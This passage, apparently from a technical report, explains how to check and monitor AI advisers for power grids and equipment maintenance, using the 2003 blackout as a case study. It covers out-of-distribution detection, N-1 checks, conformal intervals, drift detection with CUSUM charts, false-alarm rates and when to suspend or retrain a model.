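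A few of 50,000 readings will always be bad, and an adviser that stopped for each one would never give advice. One way to check whether a bad reading matters is to run the adviser twice more, with the reading set to the top and then the bottom of its plausible range. If the advice stays the same, the software can show it to the operator with a warning. If the advice changes, it depends on a value nobody knows, and the software should withhold it.

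### Resemblance to the training data

A model will produce an output for any input, even an out-of-distribution one, meaning one unlike anything in its training data. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points to ISO 21448, a car-industry safety standard. The standard emphasises defining the conditions a system is meant for, detecting when the system has left them, and then triggering a safe fallback.

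For a grid, a list may be enough to detect many of these cases. If the training data never included line B and the southern route out of service together, the software can look that up. For sensor readings, engineers often measure the distance from the training data:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new set of readings, $\mu$ is the average of the training data, and $\Sigma$ records how much each reading varies and how the readings move together. The last part is what makes the formula useful. Suppose a pump's temperature and vibration usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. Today the temperature is 1.6 standard deviations above average and the vibration is 1.6 below. Neither is remarkable alone, but the distance is 7.2. If both had been 1.6 above average, it would have been only 1.6. A hot pump that runs smoothly is rare in the data, so the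 model's estimate of its failure risk is mostly a guess. (The vibration sensor may also have come loose.)

Engineers can set the threshold so that, say, 1% of ordinary cases exceed it. But the measure can miss unfamiliar cases. If all the training data came from summer and winter, the formula would rate a mild spring day as perfectly familiar because it matches their average, even though the data contained no such day. Comparing the new case with its nearest neighbours in the training data avoids this. Using a dozen quantities chosen by an engineer also helps, because one strange reading hardly changes a distance calculated from thousands.

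An unfamiliar proposal can still be correct. Emergencies are nearly always unfamiliar, so a strict rule against unfamiliar proposals would block recommendations when operators most want help. Where a simulator exists, a warning is enough, because the physics is as valid in unusual conditions as in ordinary ones. There is no simulator for the pump, so it seems better to withhold the estimate and send someone to inspect it.

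### Limits, and the loss of one more line

Some outputs are always impossible or forbidden, such as a set-point above a generator's maximum output or a command to close a breaker that a maintenance crew has locked open. A short list of fixed rules catches these immediately.

N-1 security takes more work to check because it concerns a failure that hasn't happened yet. Suppose three equal lines, each with a limit of 400 MW, share a flow of 700 MW, and the AI proposes opening one of them, perhaps for maintenance.

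| Situation | Flow on each remaining line | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Three lines in service | 233 MW | 58% |
| Three lines, then one fails | 350 MW | 88% |
| One line opened, as proposed | 350 MW | 88% |
| One line opened, then another fails | 700 MW | 175% |

The proposal passes any check that looks only at the grid as it stands, because 350 MW is comfortably below 400. It fails N-1, since one more failure would put the last line at 175% of its limit. The original arrangement would have survived the loss of a line, so the software should reject the proposal. In general, $n$ equal lines with limit $L$ can carry a total flow $P$ securely only if

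$$P \le (n-1)\,L$$

Three lines can carry at most 800 MW, and two can carry at most 400 MW. The software can therefore report that the same proposal will pass tonight if the flow drops below 400 MW, which is more useful than a refusal alone.

An AI tool may well lack this check. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that tests switching actions in a simulator before choosing one. It won an international competition and reduced average redispatch (paying power stations to change their output) by 60% on a simulated grid with 118 substations. The program acts only when the highest line loading is unsafe, and an example of its search treats a loading above 98% as critical. Two lines at 88% would not trigger it at that threshold. Dorfer and colleagues note that the trigger could also include an N-1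 analysis.

The check should compare a proposal with doing nothing. If the grid is secure now, the check should reject any proposal that would make it insecure. If a line is already overloaded, the check should show the operator the proposal together with the risk it adds. Rejecting everything that fails N-1 would be too strict in that situation. In the case of lines A to D, line C was at 111% and no arrangement was secure, so a strict rule would have blocked every remedy and left C to disconnect automatically.

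The operator's approval comes last, once the automatic results are on the screen, because the operator's attention is scarcer than computing time. Operators may still miss errors at this point, which is a separate problem. If the operator takes ten minutes to approve and another line trips in the meantime, the simulation no longer matches the grid, so the software should repeat the limit and N-1 checks just before anyone opens the breaker.

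### How far off the prediction could be

The record of 6 October gave line C a 90% range of 243 to 257 MW after the opening of line A. A range like this is a prediction interval, and conformal prediction is a way to calculate one for almost any model, using only the model's past errors. It works like this:

1. Take $n$ past cases that the model didn't train on, and note how far each prediction was from the measured value.
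2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. To be right with probability $1-\alpha$, pick the error in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Add that error to the new prediction and subtract it to get the range.

With 99 past cases and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 7 MW, a prediction of 250 MW becomes a range of 243 to 257 MW. If the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. The model can be a neural network that nobody understands, and the errors needn't follow a bell curve.

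The range gives the software a rule for when to abstain, which means giving no advice because the prediction is too uncertain. If C's limit is 270 MW and the prediction is 265 MW, with a range of 258 to 272 MW, the software abstains because part of the range is above the limit. For a diagnosis, the method produces a set of possible faults instead of a range. A set that contains both "worn bearing" and "faulty sensor" is also a kind of abstention, but the engineer can see which two things to inspect.

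Higher certainty requires more past cases. The 99 cases are just enough for 99%, and the range is then as wide as the largest error among them. For 99.9%, the company needs at least 999 cases, which it may not have for a rare situation. Each range covers only one line, so if the adviser predicts 1,000 loadings with 90% ranges, about 100 will be outside their range at any time. To cover all the lines at once, an engineer can build the ranges from the largest error across all lines in each past case.

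The guarantee depends on new cases being like the old ones, so it weakens when conditions change. Suppose a new solar farm doubles the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range of plus or minus 7 MW now contains the true value only 59% of the time, but the screen still shows 90%. Recalculating the range from recent errors helps, as does widening it after each miss, but both react only after the model has been wrong a few times. The distance check can flag the change on the first day.

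Even in stable conditions, 90% is an average. If nine days in ten are calm, the ranges could be right 95% of the time on calm days and 45% of the time on stormy ones, and the average would still be 90%. The operator cares most about the stormy days. Engineers can calculate separate ranges for those days if they have data from enough of them.

For switching advice, the company can measure a prediction's error only when the operator carried out the proposal. If operators accept only the proposals that look safest, the measured errors come from easy cases, and the prediction ranges based on them will be too narrow for difficult ones. For refused proposals, the best available substitute for the measured error is the difference between the adviser's prediction and the simulator's.

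### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

All these checks assume that the software is running. The best-known case in which software was not running and nobody noticed did not involve AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in the United States and Canada, according to the US government's catalogue entry for the official inquiry's final report, *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004). *August 14th Blackout*, by the inquiry's U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes two failures in two control rooms that afternoon.

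One failure was at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which monitored the reliability of the grid across the region. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with too large an error because the network model showed an Indiana line as connected when it was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. To find the fault, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped (disconnected automatically), the model was wrong again, and an operator mistakenly insisted that the line was in service. The estimator and the N-1 analysis that depended on it were not back in full automatic operation until 16:04.

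The other was at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its alarm software stopped working just after 14:14. The Register (2004) reports that two processes had written to the same data at the same time, corrupting it and sending the alarm program into an infinite loop. FirstEnergy's spokesman said it took weeks of searching through millions of lines of code to find the error. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements, but the operators received no alarms and didn't know that anything was missing.

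| Time | What happened | The chance that people missed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP calls FirstEnergy about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators have no alarm for it and don't pursue it |
| 14:41 | The server with the alarm program fails, and the backup takes over the program in its stalled state | The IT staff receive a page but don't tell the operators |
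| 14:54 | The backup fails as well | Some charts in the control room show flat lines, and nobody reports it |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines, Harding–Chamberlin, trips | FirstEnergy doesn't run an N-1 analysis |
| 15:08 | The IT staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics report that everything is running | They don't ask the operators whether alarms have returned |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the 14:27 trip | The operator sees no alarm and concludes that there is no problem |
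| 15:32 | A second major line trips | Operators start to get worried calls, but think the fault is on someone else's system |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating | A third major line tripped less than a minute earlier |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the blackout spreads | |

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that until the Sammis–Star line tripped, cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could still have averted the wider blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a separate investigation, found that an automatic N-1 analysis every five to 15 minutes would have alerted FirstEnergy's operators. NERC traced every cause to decisions by people and organisations rather than to the software. For example, the trees that touched the three lines had grown too tall because FirstEnergy hadn't cut them.

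Checking a line's loading can't replace inspecting the line. The Harding–Chamberlin line tripped on contact with a tree at 44% of its rating, and the other two did so at 88% and 93%. Even a perfect adviser with a perfect simulator would have rated all three as within their limits, because those limits hold only if the space under the line is clear.

### Silence must not be read as safety

FirstEnergy's operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that their grid was fine. When AEP told them otherwise, they trusted the silence more than the call. Yet the silence itself was strange. NERC notes that on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have arrived in the hour and a half before the operators grew suspicious. If "scores" means at least 40 in 90 minutes, a random gap of 20 minutes would have a probability of about 1 in 7,000:

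$$e^{-20 \times 40/90} \approx 0.00014$$

Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps between them are more common than that. Still, a simple rule to warn operators after 20 minutes without an alarm would have alerted them at 14:34, half an hour before the first major line tripped.

NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires each transmission operator and balancing authority (the body that keeps supply and demand equal in its area) to have an alarm process monitor, which notifies operators when the alarm software fails. A parallel NERC standard requires the same of regional coordinators such as MISO. The drafters removed the word "independent" from the description of the monitor. According to the NERC rationale, it may be part of the same system, as long as it doesn't fail when the alarm software does. Using a separate computer is still the easiest way to achieve this. Such failures have continued. Companies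 voluntarily reported 521 events involving the loss of control-room software functions between October 2013 and April 2019, according to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020*.

These rules cover alarm software. An AI adviser needs the same protection, and arguably needs it more, because if it normally gives advice once a week, an afternoon without advice gives operators no reason to suspect a failure. Many programs send a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows they are running, but the adviser's heartbeat should also test whether correct advice reaches the operator. At 15:08, FirstEnergy's diagnostics reported that every process was running, even though the alarms were still frozen. Every five minutes, the monitor can submit a case with a known answer, such as lines A to D, and confirm that the right advice appears in a test window on the operator's display. If it doesn't, the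 monitor raises an alarm through a different route.

The screen should also never be blank, because a blank screen could mean that the adviser found no problem, abstained or crashed. It should show a short status message, such as "No action needed, checked 14:30" or "No advice: line C's meter is out of date". Al-Refai and colleagues list status indicators that distinguish normal operation from degraded, abnormal and unsafe states as one way to make such systems transparent. Operators should know what to do when the adviser is down. After FirstEnergy's alarms failed at 14:14, its displays still held accurate data, and operators could have gone through them by hand if they had known about the failure.

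### Checks that fail together

A check on a recommendation is worth little if it relies on the same data or software as the recommendation itself. Besides its state estimator, MISO had a tool that monitored selected groups of lines. After 15:05 this tool, too, gave wrong results, because nobody had entered the loss of Harding–Chamberlin in its model. NERC found that the tool took its outage information from a data exchange that companies didn't have to update in real time. With correct data, it would have shown the danger to the next line as early as 15:10. The two tools ran different calculations, but both depended on people to enter which lines were in service. FirstEnergy's backup server is an even clearer example, because it took over the stalled program that had brought down the first server.

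A simulation can miss many more unsafe proposals if it shares the adviser's network model. Suppose 2% of the adviser's proposals are unsafe and the simulation misses 5% of those. If the adviser's and simulation's errors are unrelated, 0.1% of all proposals are unsafe and get through. But if half of the unsafe proposals come from mistakes in a network model that the simulation also uses, it misses all of that half and still misses 5% of the rest. The share that gets through rises to just over 1% of all proposals, about ten times as many.

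The program by Dorfer and colleagues tests each action in a simulator that runs on forecasts of demand and generation. If the company then checks the chosen action in the same simulator with the same forecasts, it would catch a corrupted output but not a bad forecast. A completely independent check would be expensive, and two full network models would soon differ in trivial details. It is probably enough to make the check independent where errors are most likely. The company can, for instance, take switch positions directly from the substations, use another supplier's forecast, or simulate the proposal with demand 5% higher than expected.

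A neighbouring utility is often the easiest independent source to consult. AEP had its own equipment at the far end of the line that tripped at 14:27, and its report was correct. A disagreement with a neighbour should therefore count as a failed check, and the operator should resolve it before accepting any advice about that part of the grid.

### The price of rejecting good advice

Each check will also reject some safe proposals. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 proposals a year, of which 980 are safe, and three checks each wrongly reject 2% of the safe ones. If the checks' mistakes are unrelated, together they reject about 58 safe proposals a year. If the operator uses the battery instead, at £10,000 a time, that costs £580,000 a year. This is cheap compared with a blackout, but a fourth check would add to it even if it hardly ever caught anything new. Operators who see good advice blocked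 every week may also start looking for ways around the checks.

The time a check takes can matter more than the money it costs. At 15:35 on the day of the blackout, AEP asked PJM, the coordinator for its part of the grid, to arrange 350 MW of relief for an overloaded line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so operators tried to confirm the reason for the amount before acting. The line tripped while they were still discussing it, less than ten minutes after the overload began. A plausibility check would flag a request that large, but this one was genuine. The delay probably made no difference, because the inquiry found that even 350 MW of this kind of relief would hardly have reduced the overload. With a more effective remedy, the same delay could have caused them to lose the line.

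It makes sense to apply strict checks when the grid is secure and the proposal would only save money, since the operator loses little by refusing it. When a line is already overloaded, doing nothing is also a decision that needs checking, so the software should run "no action" through the same simulation as the proposal and show the two results side by side. The operator also needs a way to overrule the software when a check is wrong, for instance because it uses a line's summer limit on a cold day. Checks on fixed limits should be an exception, because if operators could dismiss them with a click, someone in a hurry eventually would. For those, it is better to correct the limit first, record who changed it, and then run the check again.

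## Monitoring the model over weeks and months

Each of these checks covers one recommendation. A solar forecast that is 20 MW too high passes all of them, because an error of that size is ordinary. If the forecast is 20 MW too high every day for a month, something has changed, and only someone who compares that month's forecasts with actual output will notice.

### What drifts

A model learns patterns from past data and becomes less accurate when those patterns change. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) gives three causes of drift in solar forecasts: dirt on the panels, a replaced inverter (the device that turns the panels' direct current into alternating current) and an update to the weather model that supplies the inputs. Ofgem also lists changes in how a system samples its signals and in how much staff trust the AI.

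| What changes | Example | Usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A temperature probe reads 2 °C lower after recalibration | Overnight |
| Equipment | Dirt builds up on solar panels | Months |
| Weather | A hotter summer than any in the training data | A season |
| Demand | Households install heat pumps | Years |
| Operating practice | A power station that used to run all day now starts and stops twice a day | Overnight |

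Some changes also recur. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls this recurring drift, and winter heating demand is an example. A model that adapts fully to July demand will be wrong again in January.

The remedy depends on whether the inputs have changed or the relation between inputs and outcomes has. If $x$ is the inputs and $y$ the outcome, the data follow

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

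An unusually sunny spring changes $P(x)$, the distribution of a solar forecasting model's inputs, but a good model may still predict accurately because each level of sunshine produces the same power as before. Dirt on the panels changes $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of power for a given level of sunshine, so sunshine that used to give 80 MW now gives 72 MW. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of small local grids, calls the first change data drift and the second concept drift. A monitor that checks only inputs can't detect the dirt, since the sunshine is normal. A faulty sunlight meter changes both distributions, even though the sun and the panels haven't changed.

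*Towards Continuous Power Forecasting* (He, Uhrweiller and Sick, 2026) describes a forecaster that separately tracks unfamiliar inputs and changes in the relation between the inputs and the power being forecast. An autoencoder compresses the inputs, and a second network makes the forecast from the compressed version. Unfamiliar inputs increase the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and a changed relation increases the forecast error. Each error has its own alarm threshold, so most versions of the design can update only the part that has become inaccurate. The test data cover 95 generators, consumers and groups of consumers on a regional grid over about 23 months.

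Detecting a change in the relation doesn't establish its cause. Buchberg and Nielsen (2025), in *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning*, trained models to predict how much power Vestas wind turbines normally produce at a given wind speed and air temperature, then compared later output with those predictions. Of 35 turbines, 24 declined, seven improved and four showed no significant change. Worn blades could explain the declines but not the improvements, for which repairs or recalibrated sensors are likely causes. The data came without event logs, so these causes can't be confirmed, and sensor changes could also explain some of the 24 declines.

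### When the truth arrives late or never

An engineer can measure the error of a day-ahead load forecast the next day. Predictions of generator failures 30 days ahead take at least a month to check, so if the tool starts to drift on 1 October, the company can't finish counting October's errors until the end of November.

Companies often never learn whether a recommendation was right. Suppose the tool flags 100 bearings and the company replaces them all before any fail. The tool may have prevented 100 failures or five, but the failure records would be the same. Forecasts have this problem too when people act on them. If the adviser predicts an overload on line C and the operator prevents it, the prediction looks wrong in the data.

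The company can recover part of the answer by examining the parts it removes. If a workshop finds serious wear in 60 of the 100 bearings, the tool was detecting something real, although a worn bearing might have run for another year. Where a spare pump is available and a failure would cost little, the company can also leave a few randomly chosen flagged bearings in service and watch them closely, but this would be reckless with a gas compressor. Inspectors also need to check a random sample of machines that the tool rates as healthy, because otherwise the company will count the tool's false alarms but not the faults it misses.

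Some faults leave little trace in the readings. *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* lists 73 faults from service records and rates 50 as having high potential for detection through monitoring, 16 as low and seven as unknown. A detector that found exactly those 50 would detect 68% of the faults, even though it might be doing as well as the sensors allow. The company should judge a tool against the faults it could have detected, and keep inspecting for the others.

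### Signals that arrive sooner

The outcomes that show whether the model's recommendations were right arrive late, so engineers also need signals they can read within days. Any one signal can change for harmless reasons, so watching several is safer.

| Signal | When it is known | Harmless reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs missing or out of date | At once | Planned work on a meter |
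| Distribution of the inputs | Within days or weeks | Ordinary weather |
| Disagreement with a simple benchmark model | At once | The benchmark is wrong |
| Share of recommendations that operators override | Within weeks | New staff, or a change in trust |
| Forecast error in each type of weather and load | After the outcome | Chance, if the type is rare |

To monitor data completeness, an engineer should compare today's gaps with the usual number for that plant rather than aim for zero. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the French electricity company EDF that checks next-day production forecasts for odd patterns. In one of its datasets, 28% of the labelled days had missing values, and a gap could itself be informative.

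For input distributions, companies often use the population stability index (PSI). It sorts past readings into bins and compares the share in each bin, $p_b$, with today's share, $q_b$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

A common rule raises an alarm when PSI exceeds 0.2. But with ten bins and $n$ readings, chance alone gives an average PSI of about $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 readings. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this on census data over 30 simulated days in which nothing had drifted. With 50 samples a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200, it did so on 1.6 days on average. An hourly reading gives only 24 samples a day, so a daily PSI would be nearly useless, and the company needs to pool several weeks of readings. Another detector, MMD, gave almost no false alarms but also missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced.

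Even a correct alarm about the inputs may not matter. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that such tests ignore the model's performance, so they can flag a change that does no harm. Errors are better evidence once they are available, but only if engineers separate them by weather and load, because a change in the weather can raise the average error more than a real decline in the model does. Suppose a wind forecast is usually off by 2% on calm days and 4% on stormy ones, and one day in ten is stormy. The average error is 2.2%. If the model's stormy-day error doubles to 8%, the average rises to 2.6%. If the model stays the same but four days in ten are stormy, the average rises to 2.8%.

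A simple benchmark helps for the same reason. A demand forecast, for example, might be compared with the load at the same hour last week, corrected for temperature. If both get less accurate during a storm, the storm is probably the cause, but if only the AI does, the fault is probably in the AI. Ofgem's other suggestions for a comparator include a digital twin (a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment).

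The override rate is the hardest of these signals to interpret. If operators refuse 5% of proposals in March and 20% in April, the advice may have got worse, or a new shift may be more cautious. A fall in the rate may mean that the advice has improved or that operators are accepting it without examining it. An engineer should read the recorded reasons before drawing a conclusion.

### Catching a small, steady error

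Once errors are available, the simplest monitor is a 3-sigma control chart. It raises an alarm when one error is more than three standard deviations from the usual average. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up smaller deviations. In the form given by *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020), it keeps one running total for errors that are too high and another for those that are too low:

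$$C_t^+ = \max(0,\ C_{t-1}^+ + z_t - k), \qquad C_t^- = \min(0,\ C_{t-1}^- + z_t + k)$$

Here $z_t$ is today's error, measured in standard deviations from its usual average. The allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when either total is further than $h$ from zero. Common settings are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

Suppose the daily errors of the solar forecast normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 20 MW. Dirt on the panels then makes the forecast 20 MW too high on average. The average $z_t$ is now 1, so the upper total grows by about 0.5 a day and passes 5 after roughly ten days. The 3-sigma chart raises an alarm only when a single error exceeds 60 MW, which now happens on about 2.3% of days, or once every 44 days on average.

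| Lasting shift in the average error | 3-sigma chart: average delay | CUSUM: average delay |
|---|---|---|
| None (time to a false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 days | 38 days |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 days | 10 days |
| 2 standard deviations | 6 days | 4 days |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 days | 2.6 days |

At a similar rate of false alarms, CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the 3-sigma chart, which is slightly faster for large ones. Running both makes sense, though it produces a few more false alarms. *Beta regression for time series analysis of bounded data* (2014), which applies CUSUM to influenza, uses $h = 4$. That threshold shortens the ten-day delay to about eight days but causes a false alarm every 168 days instead of every 465.

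If the errors become larger in both directions, they cancel out and neither total grows steadily. *Statistical monitoring of European cross-border physical electricity flows* (2023) therefore applies CUSUM to the squared forecast errors, which grow whether the average or the spread has changed. A wider spread matters as much to a grid operator as a shifted average, since both call for more reserve.

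### Why hourly errors break these figures

The delays in the table hold only if each error is independent of the one before, which isn't true of hourly forecast errors. If thicker cloud than expected makes the forecast too high at 10:00, it will probably be too high at 11:00 as well. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) warns that the standard figures are incorrect when errors are correlated in this way.

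Suppose each hour's error has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous hour's, and the correlation fades by the same factor every hour. The sum of many such errors varies three times as much as it would if they were independent:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.8}{1 - 0.8}} = 3$$

A CUSUM on hourly errors should give a false alarm about every 465 hours, or 19 days. With this much correlation, false alarms will be far more frequent, and a single cloudy afternoon can trigger one.

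The easiest remedy is to chart the daily average. In this example, the correlation between one day's average and the next is only about 0.1. Averaging also removes much of the noise, so a shift of one hourly standard deviation equals about 1.8 daily standard deviations, and CUSUM should catch it in about five days. The table would give a shorter detection time of ten hours for hourly data, but that figure is not valid here.

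Another remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and chart what is left over, but the prediction soon adapts to the drift. With a correlation of 0.8, a shift of one standard deviation in the errors appears on the chart as 1.67 standard deviations in the first hour and only 0.33 in every later hour. A chart that misses the shift in the first hour may take a long time to catch it. Daily averages seem the better choice for slow drift.

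Whichever chart a company picks, it should set the limits from its own history. An engineer can run the chart over a year in which the model worked well and raise $h$ until false alarms are rare enough, say two a year. The history must be long enough to estimate the normal average well. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) shows that having to estimate this average makes the time between false alarms uncertain. With only 16 independent days of data, the estimate is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation, and an offset of that size alone cuts the time between false alarms from 465 days to 139.

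### Why most fault alerts are false

False alerts can outnumber real ones when faults are rare, as with the detector that flagged about 50 healthy pumps. Turbine faults can be rarer still. Suppose a wind farm has one fault per 1,000 turbine-days, and its detector catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of healthy days. Over 100,000 turbine-days:

| | Days | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 100 | 95 |
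| No fault | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Of the 1,094 alerts, 95 are real, or 8.7%. Catching all 100 faults would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The share can also fall without any drift in the model. If better maintenance halves the number of faults, only about 4.5% of alerts will be real.

Requiring alerts on two consecutive days would remove fewer false alarms than if they were independent, because they tend to persist. If they were independent, only about ten would remain, against 90 true ones. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that faulty sensors and cables were the main cause of false alarms, and a broken cable is still broken the next day. Checking the sensor before raising the alert would probably remove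 more false alarms than the two-day rule.

Alerts can be worth investigating even when few of them are correct. If an inspection costs £2,000 and catching a fault saves £200,000, each alert is worth about £17,000 on average. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar argument about aircraft engines. Only about 20% to 37% of alerts were correct in its simulated data, but a missed engine fault could be catastrophic. The argument is weaker for an ordinary pump, and it depends on people investigating the 300th alert as carefully as the first. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms increase operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes.

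In process industries, the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator and about 300 as the most that person can manage. With 1,000 turbines, the detector above produces 11 alerts a day. Fifteen such detectors, for components such as gearboxes and blades, would produce 164, exceeding the acceptable level even without the ordinary alarms. The limits also apply to alarms that an operator notices and responds to in the control room, whereas a maintenance alert may need half an hour of investigation, so even 11 a day could take up most of a working day.

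Maintenance alerts should therefore go on an engineer's list rather than among the control-room alarms, unless someone has to act within the shift. EDF's system, for example, ranks the oddest forecasts and emails experts a short list each day. Vautier and colleagues report that the number of alarms had previously been the main difficulty, and that the experts said the list made it easier to decide what to examine. The list should also give the number of units left out, because on a bad day 40 units may be in difficulty when only ten fit.

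Most of EDF's remaining false alarms came from events unlike the training data, which suggests that drift and alarm fatigue will often occur together. Vautier and colleagues tested this by applying a model trained on one set of power-station data to data from thermal power stations. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect. This is a rough guide at best, because the thermal data contained only 12 anomalies and because anomalies were rarer there, which by itself lowers this kind of score.

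### What the official example leaves out

CISA and ASD's ACSC give a short example of how to monitor a predictive maintenance tool. The tool can read OT data but can't change anything, which is a good start. The table lists the parts of the example beside what a company would have to add.

| In the example | What to add |
|---|---|
| Recommendations about equipment downtime | What happened afterwards: wear found, failure, or neither |
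| A statistical check for outliers in the predicted downtime | A CUSUM on the errors, and a comparison with a simple rule |
| Dashboards, ideally on operators' existing screens | A named person who must respond, and a deadline |
| A log of times, inputs and outputs | A log of repairs, recalibrations and software updates |
| Security tests and network controls | Tests with planted sensor faults |

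The main gap in the statistical check is that it uses only the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts four hours of downtime per pump every month, even as the bearings wear out. The check finds no outliers and raises no alarm. If the model then correctly predicts 40 hours because of a bad batch of bearings, the check raises an alarm. Outliers are worth investigating, but they don't show whether the model is right.

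The wind turbine study lacked this log of repairs. With it, an engineer who sees seven turbines improve can check whether anyone replaced a part or recalibrated a sensor that week. The guidance also recommends performance indicators and regular reviews with suppliers and operators. It doesn't specify how poor the performance must be before operators return to the fallback, or who should decide. That is reasonable for a document written for every kind of infrastructure, but the company has to settle both questions before installing the tool.

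### Who is told, and when to suspend the model

An alarm about drift should reach the person who can do something about it. The operator needs to know at once if today's advice may be wrong. A slow rise in the average error is a matter for the engineer, and telling the operator at 3 a.m. would only add to the load. For a load forecast, the rules might look like this:

| Sign | Who is told | What happens |
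|---|---|---|
| A weather feed stops | Operator, at once | Use the previous forecasting method until it returns |
| The CUSUM raises an alarm | Engineer, the same day | Look for the cause within two working days; hold more reserve meanwhile |
| Larger errors than the previous method for two weeks | Engineer and control-room manager | Suspend the model |
| One grossly wrong forecast with no known cause | Operator and engineer, at once | Suspend the model until someone finds the cause |

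The comparison with the previous method matters because suspending the model means going back to that method, which may be less accurate. If the AI's average error rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, it has got worse, but a fallback with an error of 3.5% would be worse still. At a demand of 40,000 MW, the gap between the AI's error and the fallback's is 360 MW. In this case, the company should keep the AI running and repair it. A switching adviser needs a stricter rule, since one unsafe proposal that gets past the checks is reason enough to suspend it, even if its average performance is excellent.

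Any operator on shift should be able to suspend the model without asking permission, but only the responsible engineer should restore it. Operators who have to justify every suspension will hesitate when they are unsure. If operators could also restore the model, they might put it back in service by the next shift with the fault still unexplained.

### When retraining is the wrong repair

The engineer should find the cause of drift before retraining the model. If a sunlight meter reads 10% low, for example, a technician should repair it. A model retrained on the faulty readings will learn to correct for the error, and will then be wrong once the meter is fixed.

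Retraining a maintenance tool can make it miss the fault it is supposed to detect. Such a tool compares a machine's current behaviour with its normal behaviour. If it retrains every month on recent data, and a turbine loses a little output each month, the tool will come to treat the weakened turbine as normal. The training data should therefore come from a period when engineers know the machine was healthy.

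Parts replaced on the AI's advice cause a similar problem. If the records mark all 100 replaced bearings as "no failure", a new model will learn that hot, vibrating bearings are safe. Those cases should be labelled with the workshop's findings or left out of the training data. The model may also learn to recognise the maintenance itself. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* warns that a sudden change in a signal often means that someone has just replaced the part. A model that relies on such changes will score well on old data but give no useful warning.

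If the world really has changed, the company has to choose between retraining on a schedule and waiting for a sign of drift. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) retrained its grid models every month. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which studied forecasts of computer-server capacity, found that retraining only after detected drift took less time and usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but regular retraining was significantly better in some cases. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that retraining may not help even after a change is detected.

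Retraining a load forecasting model monthly seems sensible, because the actual load is known each day and engineers can test each new version quickly. A switching adviser is better retrained only when there is a specific reason, because each retraining creates a new version to approve.

Some systems retrain themselves. In the design that He and colleagues studied, the program collects unfamiliar cases, updates the model when it has enough of them, and puts the new version into service immediately. Some versions mix old cases into the training to keep the model from losing accuracy on older patterns, such as winter peaks. The program then resets the alarm threshold to a fixed multiple of the new model's average error. If an update doubles that error, the threshold doubles too, so the worse model can make larger errors without triggering an alarm. A company that uses such a system needs an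 additional error limit that no update can change, and someone to approve each version before it goes into service.

### Approving a retrained model

The approval test should use data from after the training period. The usual method, cross-validation, repeatedly holds back part of the data and tests the model on it. If the held-back days are scattered through the year, the model has been trained on the days just before and after each one. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) found that standard cross-validation overestimates performance when sensors drift.

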